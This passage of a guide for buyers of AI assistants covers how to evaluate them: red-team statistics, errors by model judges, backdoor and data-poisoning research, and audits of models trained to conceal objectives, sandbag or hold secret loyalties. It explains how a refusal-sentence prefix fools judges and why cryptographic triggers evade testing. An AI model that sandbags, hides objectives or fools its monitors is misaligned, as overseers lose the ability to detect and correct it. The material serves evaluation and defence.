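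Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials, and 0.01% takes 29,956. A buyer can realistically run 299 trials and perhaps 2,995.

When some trials fail, the insurer should report a range. Five failures in 20 attempts is a 25% failure rate, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. Some software estimates ranges by resampling the results, which does not work when there are no failures. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that this method gave a range of 0% to 0% for an attack that never succeeded, whereas the exact upper bound was 3.6%.

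A clean result also means little if the attacks could not have found the fault. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a system known to have the weakness. The insurer could make one by telling a copy of the assistant to confirm cover whenever a customer insists. If the attacks fail against that copy too, they are too weak to show anything about the real assistant.

Skilled attackers can therefore provide more evidence with fewer trials. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, while each prompt from a fixed list makes an unsafe system fail 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05% of the time. One campaign that fails to break the system is as reassuring as about 4,400 prompts without a failure.

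### Repeated attempts

A fraudster needs only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 10% for ten attempts, 22% for 25 and 63% for 100.

Real results seldom follow this curve, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If each of 100 scenarios fails 1% of the time, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If one scenario always fails and the other 99 never do, the average failure rate is also 1%, but no number of attempts will break more than one.

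Published results for Anthropic's models fall between these extremes. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
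| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |

The formula's result is too high when scenarios differ only in difficulty, and can be too low when the attacker learns from each refusal. The formula also leaves out defences that respond to an attack, such as a vendor blocking an account after the tenth hostile message.

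*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better method. It involves making up to 100 attempts at each harmful request, estimating how the chances of success vary between requests, and using that spread to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The paper also shows that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

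The method assumes the chances follow a smooth curve called a beta distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes an attack for which that assumption failed, because some requests worked on almost every attempt and many others hardly ever did. The insurer can avoid the assumption by reporting what it measured, such as the share of scenarios broken after one, five and 20 attempts.

### Twenty runs of the same scenario

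The insurer's 1,000 attempts provide less information than 1,000 separate scenarios would, because they repeat scenarios. Once the landlord's question about the cellar has produced a wrong answer five times, a sixth wrong answer adds little.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. A correlation of 0 means runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios. A correlation of 1 means every run of a scenario gives the same result, so 19 of the 20 runs add no information.

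*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which comes from survey research in the 1960s. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth. If the insurer's correlation is 0.3:

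- the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7;
- the 1,000 attempts are worth 1,000 / 6.7, or about 149 independent trials;
- the margin of error around the 8% grows from 1.7 percentage points to 4.4.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models mention in their answers, also ran each prompt 20 times. It measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

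The insurer would do better to write more scenarios and run each one fewer times. With 200 scenarios and five runs each, the same 1,000 attempts would give about as much information as 455 independent trials. Some repetition is still useful because it shows which scenarios fail every time and which fail only occasionally.

Near-identical scenarios, such as the landlord's question with ten different addresses, also belong in one group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating the margin of error from grouped results, so the analyst does not have to guess a correlation.

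If all 1,000 attempts are clean, the insurer can't estimate the correlation because the results don't vary, so it has to assume one. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Treating them as 149 trials gives about 2%, and treating each scenario as a single trial gives 5.8%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number of trials into the formula for clean trials is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the grouping of attempts by scenario.

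When an attacker adapts its messages, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An attacker model that sends 20 messages, each based on the last refusal, has completed one trial. Counting each message as a separate trial would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

### When the judge is wrong

The judge flagged 80 replies, but a judge can miss real failures and flag acceptable replies, so it needs two scores. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes.

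Suppose claims handlers check a sample and find that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If about 35 of the 1,000 replies are really wrong, the judge flags about 32 of them. It also flags 5% of the 965 acceptable replies, which is about 48. Together these make up the 80 flagged replies, and most are false alarms because far more replies are acceptable than wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula for working backwards from the observed rate:

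true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the insurer, that is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. A specificity of 0.97 would give a true rate of 5.7%, while 0.93 would give 1.2%. With the original scores, an observed rate below 5% would produce a negative corrected rate, which means that false alarms alone could explain everything the judge flagged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is with a poor judge.

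The correction also widens the margin of error, because the insurer has to divide the 4.4 points by 0.85 as well. The range for the true rate then runs from zero to almost 9%, even if the judge's scores are exact. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to account for uncertainty in those scores. It recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of the papers in its study and slightly different scores for the judge, and reported the middle 95% of the results.

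At this scale, people can do much of the judging. Claims handlers could read all 80 flagged replies and throw out the false alarms, leaving about 32 failures. They could then read 200 of the 920 replies that the judge passed. If all 200 were acceptable, up to 1.5% of the 920, or about 14 replies, could still be wrong by the formula for clean trials. The failure rate in these 1,000 replies would then be between 3.2% and 4.6%. This range is much narrower, but the insurer would still have to allow for the repeated scenarios before applying it to future customers.

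None of this applies to payments, which the ledger settles.

### How well model judges agree with people

The best recent judge models do fairly well. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two current models with human reviewers on whether 185 replies gave harmful help. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with the reviewers on 178 replies and Qwen3.8 Flash on 177. Most of the errors were false alarms. The counts imply a sensitivity of about 0.93 and a specificity of about 0.96 for both models, but the sensitivity is uncertain because only about 15 of the replies were harmful.

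Changing the judge can change the result. In Zhou and colleagues' pilot study, replacing one judge with the other raised the measured rate of harmful replies from 6.4% to 17.4%.

Other judges do worse, and their accuracy depends heavily on what they have to recognise. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three smaller models on 300 conversations that two cybersecurity students had labelled. The models scored 86%, 66% and 62% on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. The students also disagreed with each other on some conversations, which limits how well any judge could have matched them.

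Researchers often report agreement between the judge and people as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.85 when judging whether an agent had broken rules about reading files, but about zero on two rarer kinds of failure. Kappa can be this low when failures are rare, even if the judge and people agree on almost every case. Buyers should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity, and for the number of real failures in the sample.

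Automated judges have particular trouble with replies produced by attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four older safety judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from open models and found them little better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out ordinary refusals.

The same study found that much of the apparent success of best-of-n attacks can come from the judge's errors. If those errors are independent, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. A test that stops at the first flagged reply would then record a false positive as a successful attack. A person should confirm the flagged reply before the test counts it.

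Attackers can also hide real failures from a judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies and changed nothing else. Three small general-purpose models acting as judges then changed their verdict on 39% to 88% of the replies they had correctly flagged, while a specialised classifier almost never did. The insurer can run the same check by putting "I'm afraid I can't confirm that" in front of some wrong answers about cover and seeing whether its judge still catches them.

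A judge may also be better at scoring one product than another. Even if it is equally accurate on both, its mistakes can distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that scores about 80% of the replies from each correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. An insurer choosing between two vendors should therefore compare the judge's scores with human scores separately for each product.

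### Forecasting rare failures

A test with a few hundred inputs will probably miss a failure that only one customer question in 10,000 can trigger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from a small sample. Most of them worked at Anthropic. The method uses the fact that an input which usually gets a safe reply may still fail occasionally:

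1. Run each test input many times and record how often it fails.
2. Pick the ten inputs that fail most often.
3. Convert each failure rate p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such an input is, from one in ten to one in 100, say.
4. Draw a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer inputs.

Suppose the insurer tries 100 customer questions. The worst gets a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the tenth worst gets one 1% of the time. The line through those two points predicts that the worst of 1,000 questions would fail about 32% of the time and the worst of 10,000 about 56%. The insurer could therefore expect that 10,000 customer questions are likely to include one the assistant gets wrong more than half the time, even though no question in the test failed more than 10% of the time.

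In Jones and colleagues' main experiments, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when they used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. These experiments mostly read the probability of a particular harmful output directly from the model, which a buyer usually cannot do. In a smaller experiment that used repeated runs instead, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst input would fail more than half the time.

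Repeated runs are expensive because running 100 questions 100 times each takes 10,000 messages. The method also cannot fit a line if nothing fails. When too few inputs had failed after 100 runs, Jones and colleagues increased the number of runs per input to 500.

The method also assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. It therefore works better for forecasting failures with honest customers than with fraudsters, who change their approach when something fails. The insurer could draw its test questions from past emails and forecast how often ordinary customers will get a wrong answer about cover. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) supports this use. It estimated the risk from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries and reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%.

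### Setting a pass mark

As with the failure definitions, the insurer should decide what result would be good enough before it sees any results.

One average for all failures would hide the serious ones. NIST points out that some hijacking attacks have a low success rate but would do great damage, such as those that steal large amounts of data. The insurer should set a separate mark for each failure, and apply it to the upper bound of the range rather than the observed rate. Its marks might be:

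| Failure | Severity | Highest acceptable upper bound | Independent trials needed with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about cover | Medium | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Payment for an uncovered loss | High | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Payment to a forged account | High | 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

By this standard, the assistant's answers about cover do not pass. Their estimated failure rate is 3.5%, but the range goes up to almost 9%. There is too little evidence to tell whether the true rate is above or below the threshold. The insurer can write more scenarios and have people check the flagged replies before deciding.

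Few buyers could run 2,995 independent trials for forged accounts. It would be cheaper to rely on the rule that payments go only to the account on the policy, and to directly test the code that enforces it.

Kaur suggests basing the standard of evidence on the cost of being wrong. Suppose using an unsafe system would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the buyer initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The test then has to raise the odds that the system is safe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe system fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, this takes 915 trials without a failure. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204. Detecting a change between two versions of a system also takes large samples.

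A system that passes can still have incidents, and the attack success rate alone does not predict how many. Suppose 2% of the insurer's test invoices get an excluded claim paid. If 50 fraudsters each send one similar invoice next year, the insurer should expect about one bad payment. If nobody tries, there will be none. If one fraudster finds wording that works and sells it to the others, nearly all 50 invoices could succeed.

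The insurer's fraud team may be able to estimate how many people will try, but their methods are harder to predict. Kaur notes that a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the test inputs resemble the real ones. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The comparison doesn't measure how closely the prompts resemble real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of those, but the insurer has a small collection in its own fraud files.

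## What testing through the interface cannot find

A failure rate covers only the kinds of input that the testers thought to send. If the claims assistant misbehaved only when an email contained one odd phrase, the insurer could run 3,000 trials without discovering the fault. Auditors and researchers disagree about how much such gaps matter, and the answer depends largely on which fault the buyer is worried about.

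### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists five limitations of black-box audits. It calls for auditors to have white-box access, along with supporting material such as the model's documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms from the outside, rejected all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. The paper covers AI systems in general, whereas the insurer only wants to know whether one assistant handles the company's claims properly, and that narrower question helps O'Neil's case on some points.

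Casper and colleagues' broadest objection is that nobody can try every input. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss jailbreaks, backdoors and other unusual failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure. The auditor can also alter the model's internal values, which may expose a fault before anyone has found an input that causes it. O'Neil answered that she does not guess, because she takes all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated real people.

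O'Neil has the better argument about honest customers. The insurer can run thousands of past claims through the assistant and see whom it pays, and it would learn much less about that from the weights. But past claims contain only past frauds, so this test can miss new ones, and Casper and colleagues are right about attackers. O'Neil's method also requires records as well as a chat window. Companies that use an algorithm give her their records, sometimes because a regulator insists, but the insurer already has its own.

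A black-box auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately, for instance by testing a filter without the model behind it. O'Neil agreed but did not see this as a flaw, because she thought an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave others to find out where. That may suit a regulator, but the insurer also runs the system, so it has to know which layer stopped a forged invoice. Casper and colleagues are therefore right that this is a limitation, although the insurer can learn some of what it needs by changing its own settings one at a time.

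Black-box results can also mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases and leave the flaw in place. O'Neil said she does not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a whole battery of tests. An insurer that compares payments to customers with different surnames can take the same view, because the payment affects customers however the model arrived at it. But the insurer should write new test cases for each round in case the vendor has seen the old ones.

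White-box access would provide a kind of evidence that testing through the interface cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal computations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence that the model does not pander in this way.

Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" and would test for harm instead. But an insurer that turns down a claim usually has to give the customer a reason, and the assistant will not reliably give the true one. White-box methods might be more reliable, if the developer agreed to run them. It would be simpler for a claims handler to check the claim against the policy and write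 the reason.

Finally, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box results give little help with repairs. O'Neil replied that repairs are an engineer's job, and that an auditor who also sold them would have a conflict of interest. She is right about the buyer. The insurer cannot retrain the model, but it can lower a payment limit, withdraw a permission or send the vendor a transcript without needing the weights. The developer does need the weights, because training a model on the examples that went wrong can leave the underlying problem in place.

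### Trigger phrases

Backdoors are the hardest faults to find from outside. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger and behave normally the rest of the time. In a claims assistant, the trigger might be an unusual phrase that makes the model recommend payment. A dishonest employee of the developer could plant a backdoor, and a stranger might too, because developers train their models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

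Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text the stranger would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

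The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results do not prove that a stranger could backdoor a commercial assistant. Leading models are much larger than those tested, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

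If a model has a trigger phrase, random testing will almost certainly miss it. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The main model in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and one of the triggers is four tokens long. There are 49,152 to the fourth power, or about 5.8 million trillion, possible four-token phrases. If the insurer sends 1,000 messages of 100 random tokens each, a four-token phrase can begin at 97 places in each message, so the test tries at most 97,000 of those phrases.

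| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Chance that 1,000 random messages contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 49,152 | 87% |
| 2 tokens | 2.4 billion | 1 in 24,000 |
| 3 tokens | 119 trillion | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 4 tokens | 5.8 million trillion | 1 in 60 trillion |

At a million messages a day, the insurer could expect to hit the four-token trigger about once in 165 million years. Realistic messages would not help, because a sensible attacker picks a phrase that customers never write.

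An attacker model that learns from refusals would not be much better at finding a backdoor. It improves by building on attempts that almost work, and a well-made backdoor gives no sign that an attempt was close. Souly and colleagues tested their models on phrases that resembled the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally.

Someone with the weights has a better chance of finding a backdoor. Khilar compared suspect models with their originals and recovered part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the suspect models. But the models were small, and an attacker who knew the method could train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor.

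Microsoft has a scanner that looks for triggers by running the model and examining its internals. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models that had a fixed harmful output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner first lets the model write freely, in the hope that it will repeat some of its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of that first step on a model whose backdoor concerned Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

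### A backdoor that provably defeats testing

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some backdoors have triggers that a tester would not find even with a cleverer search.

Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The firm then secretly sells a service to applicants, telling them how to change a few insignificant digits in their application so that the program always approves it. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which also let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. It works like this:

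1. The firm creates a secret key, which produces signatures, and a matching public key, which checks them.
2. It builds the program to treat the least noticeable part of each application as a possible signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is in practically every honest application, the program gives its normal answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the program gives whatever answer the firm wants.

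Without the secret key, finding an input that sets off the backdoor amounts to forging a signature. The theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, a dishonest trainer can put such a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient method of sending inputs and reading outputs can tell the result from the honest version. Catching the fraudsters' applications would not help the bank much either, because even after seeing many of them, it could not produce a new one.

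The theorem shows what a malicious trainer could do, but it is not evidence that any vendor has done it. It also does not cover accidental faults. If the claims assistant misreads the exclusion for flood damage, a tester can find the mistake by asking about floods, because no secret key hides it. Goldwasser and colleagues studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than assistants that hold conversations and use tools, but a long email would have plenty of room for a signature.

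The theorem also does not establish whether an auditor could detect the backdoor by reading the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from such an auditor, although even with the weights, the auditor could not find an input that triggered the backdoor. They proved in a second theorem that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone with the weights and the training data, but only for simple networks built on random features. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built a network with such a backdoor using ordinary scientific software. In statistical tests, they found no difference between it and a clean model.

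Most outsiders probably cannot plant a backdoor locked with a secret key, because doing so seems to require more control over training than they get by poisoning the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors in which the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. It proves that a model can learn the rule from those examples only if a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn it too. The insurer could not carry out this defence, since it has neither the weights nor a collection of triggered inputs.

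A buyer can also limit the damage from a backdoor it cannot detect, for example by allowing payments only to the account on the policy. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking for defences that do not depend on detection. One such defence of theirs adds small random changes to each input before the model processes it. This can spoil the signature, but only if the changes are larger than the attacker allowed for.

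### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers have also tested auditors by planting hidden behaviour in a model and seeing who could find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. The team that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data.

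That result supports Casper and colleagues, but one team's loss is weak evidence, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The contest also cannot show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, since the losing team had neither.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, in which black-box tools did best. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had the model continue the beginnings of many different texts without the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than the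 best black-box ones, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. With that tool, models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

A buyer who works through a chat window cannot count on these results. The three best tools let the agent continue raw text, write the beginning of the model's own reply, or make the model write the user's messages. Few finished products allow any of these. The insurer's access is closer to that of the agent that could only hold conversations, and even that agent could set the system prompt. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

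Auditors did badly when the people hiding the behaviour worked hard to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, two of them to score below their ability on some tests, which is called sandbagging. The other team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify those two by reading transcripts, varying prompts and measuring the models' internals, and classified only one of the five models correctly. Measuring internals was more useful than reading transcripts, but it also raised false alarms.

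In the next round, the auditors could also train the models, and they got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer brought every sandbagging model up to its full ability. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An insurer has little reason to worry about hidden abilities in its claims assistant, so the result matters more to a public body that relies on a test to show that a model cannot do something dangerous.

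In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty in models of three sizes. The models encouraged extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. Auditors using five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty when they did not know whom it served, even if they knew what triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, the highest detection rate for any combination of technique and model was 17%. Checking the training data worked better. A model that read random samples could identify poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data, though it made more mistakes as that share fell.

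A buyer that uses a system for one purpose has an advantage over a general auditor in looking for hidden loyalties. Someone who planted a loyalty in an insurer's claims assistant would probably want it to favour a particular builder, garage or solicitor, and the insurer's ledger lists the ones it has paid. The insurer can submit identical invoices under each name and compare the payments. This test would still miss a loyalty that appears only in unusual circumstances, or one that favours a firm the insurer has never paid.

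Black-box testing works best when a fault affects many inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or made the risk jump at an implausible point. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times. It could only request predictions, and it was not told that flaws had been planted. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. When Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two clean models, its descriptions of what the models computed were hardly more accurate.

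A hospital could use the same approach on a risk score it has bought, if the vendor allows enough queries. The flawed models underestimated risk for groups that made up 6% to 13% of patients. Even for the smallest group, 50 randomly chosen patients would include at least one member about 95% of the time, whereas random testing could miss a four-token trigger for millions of years. The hospital would also have to check what the auditor reported. Of 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those that failed were real but small jumps in the predicted risk, and 15% of the 1,089 were not in the model at all. A simple script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

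### How much assurance each level of access supports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. Each level requires more access than the one before.

| Level | What auditors can reach | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
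| 2: moderate | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; interviews with staff | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in whatever they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
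| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 immediately achievable. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

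The insurer's own tests fall short even of level 1, because the insurer cannot switch off the developer's filters or compare versions of the model. Even at level 1, auditors take most of the audited company's statements on trust, so the insurer cannot vouch for the developer, however well it tests. Neither a good audit report nor the vendor's results can replace the insurer's own tests.

If a vendor offers such a report, the insurer should check exactly what it covers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which a sound finding about one part leads people to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Auditors might examine a developer's best-known product while the insurer's vendor uses a cheaper model with weaker safeguards. A developer might also protect its public API well and store the weights carelessly. Thieves could then run the stolen model without its safeguards and practise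 their attacks on it, and no test of the claims assistant would reveal that risk. (A report can also go out of date when the vendor changes the system.)

### Who can find which faults

The table lists the minimum access a buyer needs for a realistic chance of finding each fault. "Logs" here includes records of filter decisions, tool requests and retrieved passages.

| Fault | Access needed | How to look for it |
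|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to common questions about cover | Buyer alone | Replay past questions and compare the replies with the policy wording |
| Unequal treatment of similar customers | Buyer alone | Submit claims that differ only in the customer's name |
| Payments to the wrong account | Buyer alone | Check the payment ledger |
| Weakness to known jailbreaks and injections | Buyer alone | Run the attacks, remembering that a clean result covers only those methods |
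| Favouritism towards a firm the buyer already deals with | Buyer alone, unless the circumstances are unusual | Submit identical invoices under different firms' names |
| A model that obeys an attack which a later check stops | Logs | Look for tool requests that the check refused |
| Wrong answers caused by a bad document search | Logs | Read the passages that the search retrieved |
| A filter that hides a leak in the model | Logs | Compare the model's draft with the reply that went out |
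| Loyalty to a person or firm nobody suspects | Vendor or developer | Examine the training data |
| A trigger phrase from poisoned data | Vendor or developer | Examine the training data and scan the weights, though both can miss it |
| Abilities that the model conceals | Vendor or developer | Train a copy on correct answers and test it again |
| Poor protection of the weights | Vendor or developer | Audit the company's security |
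| A backdoor locked with a secret key | Vendor or developer, and perhaps not even they | Inspect the model and how the developer trained it, and limit what the assistant can do |

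## Whether the tested system is the one in service

A test result describes the assistant on the day of the test. The vendor may have since changed the model, the system prompt or a filter without telling the insurer. If the vendor ran the test tenant on a different model from the live service, the result may never have applied to the live service.

### How a result stops applying

A newer model can be easier to attack than its predecessor. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three models on matched attacks. Fable 5 resisted them much better than Opus 4.8, but the next minor release, Fable 5.1, lost most of that gain. Each model was also weak against a different kind of request, so a buyer who relied on an earlier model's results would have watched for the wrong attacks.

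Updates can also remove faults. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) presents a test of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas. While it was being designed, Google twice replaced the version of Gemini being tested. In some of the worst categories, such as encouraging violence, the latest version's attempt rate was about 50 percentage points lower than that of earlier versions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused requests substantially less often than their predecessors. A claims assistant that refuses less often might turn away fewer valid claims or disclose more fraud checks, and the insurer would have to retest to find out which.

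A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In the same year, infrastructure faults degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). A host might also switch to a lighter model at busy times, so an insurer that tests on a quiet Sunday may miss what customers get on the morning after a storm.

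Hosts can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised one, whose weights are stored with less precision. The worst documented cases of substitution involve unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 connections that three such resellers sold under the names of well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers. A vendor that buys directly from Google or AWS is much less likely to have this problem, so the insurer should ask which firms stand between its vendor and the model developer.

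Vendors sometimes advertise a score earned by a different version of a model from the one they release. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. That score put Maverick second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes in *llama 4*, credited the score to "an experimental chat version". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. The downloadable model came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

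Software vendors, too, can demonstrate a product on a better model than the one they deliver or, as vendors did in Ontario, submit outputs produced offline.

### Comparing two batches of answers

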